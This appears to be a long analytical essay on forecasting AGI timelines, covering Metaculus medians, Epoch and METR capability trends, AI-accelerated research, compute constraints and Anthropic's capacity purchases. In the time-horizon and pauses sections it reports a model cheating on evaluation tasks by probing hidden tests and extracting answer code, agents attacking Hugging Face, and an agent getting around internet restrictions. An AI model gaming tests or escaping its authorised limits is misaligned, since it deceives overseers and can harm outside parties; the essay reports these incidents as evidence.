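On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI was beating most forecasts of its test scores. The date has moved oddly before. It started at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then gradually rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, before falling sharply again in April 2022, when Google showed that making a model larger and training it with more computing power still improved its performance.

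Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded a median forecast of 2028 at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In July 2026, after nearly four years of major advances in AI, the median was almost the same, at August 2028.

The question's requirements may be part of the explanation. A single system must do well on the SAT (an American college-entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to judges. Somebody has to assemble such a system and organise the tests. In 2022 one of the site's top 100 forecasters was already more worried about whether any AI *would* take all the tests than whether one *could* pass them. A two-year wait for someone to run the tests hardly affects the forecast when capable AI seems twenty years away, but it makes up most of the remaining time once AI can nearly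 pass. The forecast date can then move later even as AI improves.

Some of the movement could also be arithmetic, because time passing without the milestone rules out early dates and pushes any forecaster's median later. The group's median can move too when different people come back to the question. Kokotajlo once admitted that he hadn't updated his Metaculus forecast for about two years, and said that people tend to rethink their timelines when a dramatic release gets everyone talking.

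Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, so the later date is poor evidence that AI progress has disappointed forecasters. Metaculus has some skill at forecasting AI. An analysis that Alexander cites compared its forecasts on 56 AI questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 0.88 points on those questions, versus 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions in the analysis.

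### What a fair score would need

Comparing long-range forecasters fairly requires recording their forecasts in advance and then scoring all of them, including the dull ones. The AI Futures Project has started to do this, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites the public to take part. The forecasts should also date from about the same time, because someone forecasting time horizons in May 2026 knows much that a forecaster in August 2025 did not.

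Everyone must also be answering the same question, which is hard to ensure. The Forecasting Research Institute once described an answer from its expert panel as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects nearly all the panellists to recognise it if it happens, should give a median estimate close to zero, because most likely almost nobody will choose "rapid". It would be unfair to score that expert as having given rapid progress a near-zero probability.

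The score must reward honest probabilities. A common choice is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so that the best possible score is zero. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts on AI gave 9%. (Only five of those experts answered.) The scores will be:

| Outcome by 2030 | Experts on AI | Superforecasters | Gap |
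|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom agrees that AGI exists | −2.41 | −4.61 | 2.20 |
| He does not | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

If AGI is judged not to have arrived by the deadline, the superforecasters, who gave it a 1% chance, will score slightly better than the experts, who gave it 9%. If it is judged to have arrived, the experts will win by a margin about 26 times as large. A decade without AGI would therefore do little to show which forecast was better, and each uneventful year is only weak evidence for the sceptics.

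Because the final answer may come too late to be useful, forecasters would also need to predict what will happen before then. Forecasters with medians of 2030 and 2050 could each predict how many customer-service jobs will exist in 2028, or how often a household robot will successfully clear the table. The best questions are those on which their answers differ most, and they should cover enough kinds of work that one better language model isn't enough to resolve them all. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so some individuals should be worth identifying even where the panel's median did badly.

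The next large group of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030, including how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work and how much of American GDP comes from software and information services. The scores will be some of the first evidence, from forecasts made eight years ahead, of whether people who understood AI's progress also understood its effects on the economy.

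## Whether the recent pace of progress will hold

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive mostly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Progress sped up sharply in 2024. A forecaster who expects the faster pace to continue gets a much earlier date than one who expects the older pace to return, even if they agree about what AI can do today.

### Two lines through the same index

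The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores on a scale with no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Epoch has drawn two straight lines through models that set a record on release. One runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises 6 points a year. The other starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and rises 14 points a year.

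The faster line reaches 170 at the start of 2027. Three more years at 14 points a year would bring the index to 212, while three years at 6 points a year would bring it to 188. That 24-point gap is as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At 6 points a year, the index would not reach 212 until 2034.

So far, the slower trend line has underestimated progress. Extending it in early 2025 would have given a record of about 144 by June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

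The cause of the 2024 speedup is less clear. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster, but not until October. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't have caused the whole speedup, because OpenAI released the first one five months later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. A pair of straight lines did best across three of its four measures of capability, but several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. The data are therefore consistent with both steady progress at the new pace and progress that is still speeding up.

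The fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so researchers could easily have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The faster trend may therefore describe checkable work better than work in general.

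### Why time horizons have become hard to read

METR estimates a model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate across task lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. This works well when the model completes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. Horizons above 16 hours are hard to estimate because the model completes nearly every task, leaving too few failures to show where the crossing lies. The result then depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

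Cheating makes those few tasks matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
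|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Whether these runs should count as successes or failures depends on whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly, and the answer probably varies from run to run. Leaving the runs out avoids that question but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of work.

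The highest of the three estimates of Sol's time horizon is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress, and it comes from one decision about scoring. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That was sensible, but it used the trend to interpret a measurement that would normally test the trend.

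Requiring 80% success avoids some of this trouble. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, about three hours, is well within the range that METR's tasks cover, while its 50% horizon is at or beyond the edge. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes that model's horizon at least five times shorter, which delays any given milestone by nearly ten months at the four-month doubling rate. The delay stays the same as AI improves, provided the fitted curve stays equally steep, so a stricter requirement doesn't by itself imply slower progress.

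Many employers would want a success rate far above 80%. Extending Mythos Preview's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes and a delay of more than two and a half years. This is only an illustration, because nobody has enough data to know whether the curve holds that far out.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to a working year in about May 2028.

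The same update found AI much weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the fast trend has continued on longer tasks, but these results give no reason to expect it on work that is hard to check.

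### Whether the trend matches work inside the laboratories

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Naam finds that the gap is widening and, like other critics of benchmarks, attributes it to the tidiness of benchmark tasks.

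This counts against the view that the pace will hold, since AI would have to speed up this kind of work to accelerate its own development. However, four months is only about long enough for one doubling. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give better models vaguer and harder work, the measured success rate could stay low while AI becomes more useful to them.

Spending on coding agents at OpenAI fits that explanation. In a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. But the researchers aren't spending their own money, so this is better evidence that they use the agents heavily than that the agents are worth the cost. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR reported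 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

Repeated tests on the same real tasks could show whether AI is improving as quickly at messy work as at tidy work. A company's daily work can't show this because the mix of tasks changes.

### When AI research would accelerate itself

AI that helps improve AI creates a feedback loop. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each gain in AI speeds up research more than the rising difficulty slows it down.

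Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if AI companies stopped adding staff and computing power. Their condition has three parts:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

- The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it gets the same result with less computing power. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
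- The capability gain from efficiency comes from Epoch's index. One more point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
- The research gain from capability is the extra research effort that one more index point provides. With the other two values fixed, it has to exceed 15%.

Nobody has measured the research gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

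That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One estimate they list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other evidence points the opposite way. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a gain of only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold if progress stayed the same. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

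In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is a good reason to doubt that such an acceleration has already begun, but a much weaker reason to think that none will begin in 2027.

A loop can also make progress much faster without becoming self-sustaining. The same model implies that, if all its values stay constant:

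eventual pace = pace without feedback / (1 − s)

Here s is the research gain per point divided by the gain needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If the gain is 9% and the gain needed is 15%, s is 0.6 and the eventual pace is 2.5 times as fast. This speedup requires staff and computing power to keep growing as before, because the loop only multiplies the effect of their growth.

This helps reconcile the economists' result with the evidence from Anthropic. In September the company said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The estimates then rose with newer models. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. Infobae reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. A strong loop below the threshold could produce about this much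 acceleration, close to twofold.

Epoch's public scores show a similar speed-up at Anthropic. Its best models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic was partly catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind the best model when it came out and Fable 5 set a record. Across all companies, the records since September 2024 still fit a straight line well. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

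The loop could also weaken after a promising start. If a piece of training software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then has to wait for progress on the rest.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but so far takes only the low-hanging ones. METR tested a similar idea using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had already made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that when METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, the models made only small contributions.

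There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at choosing what to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were useless, unless choosing the next step in a project is much easier than designing a whole one.

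### Computing power, electricity and finance

As long as the loop is below the threshold, the pace depends on how quickly companies can add other inputs, most importantly computing power. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By their figures, this growth adds about 10 points a year to Epoch's index, and a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7. The total of 17 is a little above the 14 points a year that Epoch observes, so the calculation is rough but plausible.

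If training compute only doubled each year, the index would rise by about 12 points a year by the same calculation. If compute stopped growing, the index would rise by about 7, close to the pace before 2024. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, as Erdil argues. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. Some algorithmic improvements also help much more at large scale, so companies could discover them but lack the chips to benefit.

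The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If the largest American technology firms' capital expenditure doubled each year from over $700 billion in 2026, it would reach nearly $6 trillion in 2029, around a fifth of current annual US GDP. Spending can't keep doubling for long after that unless AI makes the economy much larger, a limit Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP.

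Electricity and local opposition could slow construction sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That total is only about 12% of one year's planned spending, so cancellations have not yet slowed construction much. Memory could be a tighter limit. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and new factories take years to build.

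Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he put it in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. He argues that companies made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it uses half the budget, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from letting models work longer on each answer, which raises the cost of every answer.

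Ord's argument explains both why progress sped up in 2024 and why the faster pace might not last. The main reply is that AI companies may now have another source of gains, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI rather than to computing power. But METR's tentative forecast that there will be no clear bottleneck extends only to autumn 2027, so Ord could still be right about later years.

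### Pauses as a source of error

Progress can also slow because people decide to slow it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

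A two-week pause would delay general AI by only about two weeks, but a long halt imposed by governments or agreed between companies would push the date back substantially. Some forecasters leave out such a halt by assuming that AI will advance as fast as technically feasible. The AI Futures Project's November forecast and the AI Impacts survey's date of 2047 both exclude it.

A forecast that assumes no halt in AI development is usually too early as a prediction of when AGI will actually arrive. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a halt, and there is a 20% chance of a halt long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 40%. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a halt also becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable of causing harm. Allowing for a halt should therefore mainly reduce the probability of AGI arriving on the earliest dates, which would require very fast progress.

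Shelving a release affects only some milestones. A system that OpenAI kept to itself would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but it could still meet Kokotajlo's. It could also speed up OpenAI's research if staff were allowed to use it.

### What to look for in 2027

Epoch's faster line reaches about 184 at the end of 2027. If the pace instead fell back to 6 points a year from January, the record would be about 176. Individual scores are uncertain by around 3 points either way, so a result near 180 would do little to show which pace had held. The other measures in the table would help show why the pace had changed.

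| Measure | Would favour the recent pace or faster | Would favour a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Record on Epoch's index at the end of 2027 | 184 or more | 176 or less |
| Extra research effort from each index point | More than 15% | Still about 9%, or lower |
| Length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time | Doubles about every four months | Keeps growing much more slowly than METR's trend |
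| AI-designed evaluations | METR's staff start using some | METR's staff still find none useful |
| Yearly growth in training compute | Fourfold or more | Twofold or less |

Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people who expect general AI late reconsider: AI completing multi-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first seems fairly close, since AI can reportedly complete test tasks that would take a person about a working week. But it succeeds on only 50% of them, which is well short of dependable work on real projects.

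If companies stop training for several months in 2027, a low score on Epoch's index would no longer be good evidence of a technical limit. Forecasters would have to compare the pace before and after the pause, and check whether unreleased models had kept improving during it.

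## How much computing capacity to buy before the revenue is known

AI companies have to order computing capacity one to two years before they use it, so they commit before they know whether the recent pace will hold. In his February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei told Patel that being wrong by a year could bankrupt Anthropic.

Patel had asked why Amodei wasn't buying all the capacity he could get if he expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure when the revenue would come. He said customers might start paying trillions of dollars one or two years after such a system existed, and he could even "stretch it to five years". He gave even odds that general AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2029, in which case the revenue could arrive at any time from early 2028 to early 2034. Yet Anthropic had to decide in 2026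 how much capacity to have at the end of 2027.

### How a late start becomes a huge loss

Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, reaching $1 billion at the end of 2024 and roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei imagined reserving enough computing capacity for that outcome, which would cost $1 trillion a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027.

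| Growth from $10 billion at the end of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Total shortfall before revenue covers the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | About $400 billion |
| Tenfold a year, after a year's delay | $10 billion | $100 billion | About $600 billion |

The last column assumes that growth continues at the same rate until revenue reaches $1 trillion a year, and it leaves out salaries and all other costs. By comparison, Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors in total, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

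Amodei also said that revenue of $800 billion would be too little, and that "there's no hedge on earth" that could save him. That example is less convincing, because if revenue grows tenfold a year, it passes $800 billion only five weeks before it reaches $1 trillion. The shortfall over those weeks would be about $10 billion, which Anthropic could probably borrow. Revenue of $800 billion would be ruinous only if growth then stopped, leaving a shortfall of $200 billion every year.

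Timing mistakes cost more when a company expects to grow faster. If growth comes a year late, a company that expected revenue to double every year has half the revenue it planned for, and one that expected tenfold growth every year has a tenth.

### A rule for buying ahead

Suppose a company must decide today how much capacity to have in two years. Demand, measured by what customers would pay, will be 40, 100 or 200, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each unit of capacity can serve one unit of revenue and costs 0.6, even if it stands idle. If the company buys Q and demand turns out to be D:

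profit = min(Q, D) − 0.6Q

An extra unit is worth buying if the company has more than a 60% chance of using it. That chance is 75% for units between 40 and 100 and 25% for units between 100 and 200, so buying 100 units is best on average.

A second company might expect AI to arrive sooner. If it gives the same three outcomes probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, its median forecast for demand is 200 instead of 100.

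| Capacity bought | Profit if demand is 40 | If 100 | If 200 | First company's average | Second company's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| About 92 | −15 | 37 | 37 | 24 | 31.5 |
| 100 | −20 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 34 |
| 200 | −80 | −20 | 80 | −10 | 44 |

Judged by averages alone, the second company should buy twice as much as the first. But suppose that a loss above 15 would bankrupt either of them, and neither will accept any risk of that. The most they can buy is then:

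largest safe purchase = (lowest demand + largest bearable loss) / cost per unit = (40 + 15) / 0.6 ≈ 92

The probabilities don't appear in this formula. Both companies buy about 92, although one of them thinks demand will probably be 200.

If the second company bought about 192, its average profit would rise by about 12. It would survive the middle outcome but go bankrupt in the lowest one, which has a 10% chance. The extra profit isn't worth that risk if the company's future is worth more than about 117, or a little over one year's revenue in the middle case. Investors valued Anthropic at far more than a year's revenue. Semafor's *What’s behind Anthropic’s $65B raise?* reports that Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, when its annualised revenue was in the tens of billions. Somebody who expects AGI in 2028 should value the company's future especially highly, and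 so be even less willing to risk bankruptcy in 2027.

Patel told Amodei that his purchases seemed to fit the view that trillions in revenue are ten years away. They fit both that view and Amodei's stated views, because a purchase limited by fear of bankruptcy reveals little about the buyer's median date.

Patel's better objection was that buying too little could also be fatal. A company with a country of geniuses could have them do AI research or start businesses, so it wouldn't have to wait for other firms to become customers. A rival that had bought more capacity might then pull far ahead. Amodei replied that the rival might go bankrupt first, and that research has diminishing returns. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing and raises the share for research from 50% to 70%, which gives it only 1.4 times as much computing power to train a model. He thought the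 extra $20 billion would often be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. His answer is weaker if AI research becomes self-accelerating, because a small lead could then grow.

### What the companies bought

A company that can survive a bigger loss can buy more capacity on the same forecast. If the second company in the example could lose 80 instead of 15, it could safely buy the full 200. The largest technology firms are closer to this position because they have other profitable businesses. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists capital expenditure plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. Anthropic had announced $50 billion of spending on American infrastructure, but not for any single year. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon's plan had risen to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE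 put Alphabet's at $195–205 billion.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Wachter and Wachter could justify spending on that scale only by assuming a good chance of much faster economic growth.

OpenAI doesn't have an older business to fall back on, but it planned to build much more than Anthropic. In 2025 it announced partnerships for data centres that could draw more than 30 gigawatts of electricity, compared with Anthropic's reported plan for at least ten over several years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $10–15 billion a year, so 30 gigawatts would cost $300–450 billion a year if OpenAI used all of it.

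Many details of those partnerships are unclear, and OpenAI's commitments for 2026 are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that they come to about $50 billion, roughly three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. Amodei said some unnamed competitors gave him the impression that they had "not written down the spreadsheet", but OpenAI's actual spending for the year looks less reckless than its announcements.

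The industry as a whole is making much the same bet that Amodei refused to make alone. He estimated that companies were building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year at his prices. He thought revenue would probably keep up, and found it hard to imagine that AI companies wouldn't be earning trillions before 2030.

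### How Anthropic's forecast turned out

In May, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing at a pace that would multiply its business by 80 over a full year. Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year* reports that the company's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. At the 80-fold pace, the business would triple every three months, compared with the 78% rise implied by the plan.

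Growth then slowed sharply, so within nine months Anthropic had grown both much faster and much slower than it planned for. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That pace is about 4.4-fold a year, slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would bankrupt a company that bought computing capacity for tenfold growth.

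Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was already above the roughly $74 billion investors had forecast for the end of the year. If it kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would reach about $104 billion by the end of December, almost exactly on the tenfold path. OpenAI's run rate is less certain. PYMNTS puts it near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that it was close to $70 billion.

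Anthropic has also committed itself to much more spending. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found commitments of $542–567 billion in the company's October filing. By November, EconoTimes put the total, including leases, at $900.9 billion. The trillion dollars that Amodei said he couldn't buy was an annual figure, whereas this total is spread over many years. About $450 billion of it falls due by the end of 2030, and the company's filing spreads nearly all the rest of the commitments it lists over 2031 to 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

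Forlini dates contracts worth $417 billion to 31 December 2025. If that date is right, Amodei had already signed them, with revenue of only about $10 billion a year, when he described his caution to Patel. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, so the yearly bill would be much smaller than $417 billion, but still large for a cautious buyer.

Anthropic's computing bill through 2030 averages a little over $100 billion a year. In the third quarter, the company took in $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need about $180 billion in annual revenue, slightly below its target of $190–200 billion for 2028.

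The company could survive for some time if it missed this target. Zvi puts its cash at $131 billion. Before salaries and other costs, that would cover the gap between revenue and the average computing bill for about five years if revenue stayed at $81 billion, or about two years if revenue fell by half. The second case matters because Anthropic can't easily leave its computing contracts, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Reuters reported that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion either couldn't be cancelled or was payable even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity.

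Some of the newer contracts are more flexible. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements either depend on a supplier getting finance, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Anthropic can also end its two large rental agreements with SpaceX, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. This limits its losses if customers leave. But SpaceX can end them too, before the longer-term capacity meant to replace them is ready.

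### Whether his caution cost Anthropic capacity

Anthropic's IPO filing describes a business in which "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Amodei blamed the shortage on unexpected growth. Formosa Deportiva's *Director ejecutivo antropico dice que el crecimiento de 80 veces*, a Spanish version of a CNBC report, adds that Anthropic had acknowledged worse reliability and performance, especially at peak hours.

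Anthropic's early profits are also evidence that it bought too little. Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand, because customers then use capacity intended for research. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but by its own adjusted measure it was profitable in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company linked to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

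However, ordering more capacity in February would not have prevented the spring shortage, because capacity takes a year or two to arrive. Anthropic had made the relevant decisions in 2024 and 2025. Even a company that had bought enough for tenfold annual growth would have run short when revenue tripled in three months.

The shortage was also partly Anthropic's choice. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, the company used at most 27% of its computing capacity to serve paying customers and at least 66% for training, research and internal work. It could have served more people by doing less research, but that might have left it with worse models to sell a year later. Zvi attributes the third-quarter slowdown mainly to customers preferring its rivals' models, though this is hard to separate from the effect of the capacity shortage.

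Anthropic closed part of the gap by renting computing capacity at the last minute. It agreed to pay as much as $120.5 billion through 2029 for SpaceX's chips, and its amended filing lists $5.0 billion for costlier short-term computing in a single quarter. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate it would spend almost $40 billion a year, not far below OpenAI's $50 billion.

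Buying computing capacity late is expensive. Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, notes that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the going hourly rate for computing, which had risen 40% since February. Anthropic can afford such prices for the capacity it uses to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, so it would still keep about 70 cents if those costs doubled.

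In the worked example, suppose the second company can rent extra capacity at the last minute for 0.9 per unit instead of 0.6. If it buys 92 units in advance, this option raises its average profit from 31.5 to about 39, compared with 44 for buying 200 in advance. Last-minute renting therefore recovers about three-fifths of the profit the company would otherwise lose by buying 92 units instead of 200.

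Renting late works only while somebody has capacity to rent out. If AI could do a human software engineer's job on one high-end chip, Patel estimates that the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. He recognises that millions of extra engineers would reduce what each one is worth, but even a much smaller price increase would wipe out the benefit of renting late. A cautious buyer is therefore well protected only if AGI comes late, because an early arrival could leave it paying far more for capacity or unable to rent any.

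The purchase Amodei rejected in February still looks far too large. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% a quarter throughout 2027, it would end that year at about $460 billion, less than half of what the company would need to pay a trillion-dollar computing bill. He should probably have bought more capacity, but nowhere near that much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 19 November that he still found Anthropic's needs hard to predict.

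### From capability to income

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, but he described several delays to Patel. Individual developers can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, immediately. At a large food distributor, lawyers and security staff first have to approve the tool, then executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Some of AI's most valuable products would take even longer. An AI system might design a cure in days, but a company would have to test and manufacture it, and even the COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

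Patel thought people used slow adoption as an excuse for AI that wasn't good enough. Employers pay people some $50 trillion a year, although every new employee takes time to find and train. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already done the job well. He argued that if AI could do the job, employers would adopt it faster than they hire people.

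The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same US Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using it in a little under five years. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, so most of its growth probably came from heavier use by existing customers, or from a few large new ones, rather than from AI reaching many more businesses. Amodei said in May that software engineers adopt new technology fastest and show what will happen across the economy. But they may be unusual, because their work is easy to check and already done on a computer.

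Using more AI doesn't necessarily make customers more money. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

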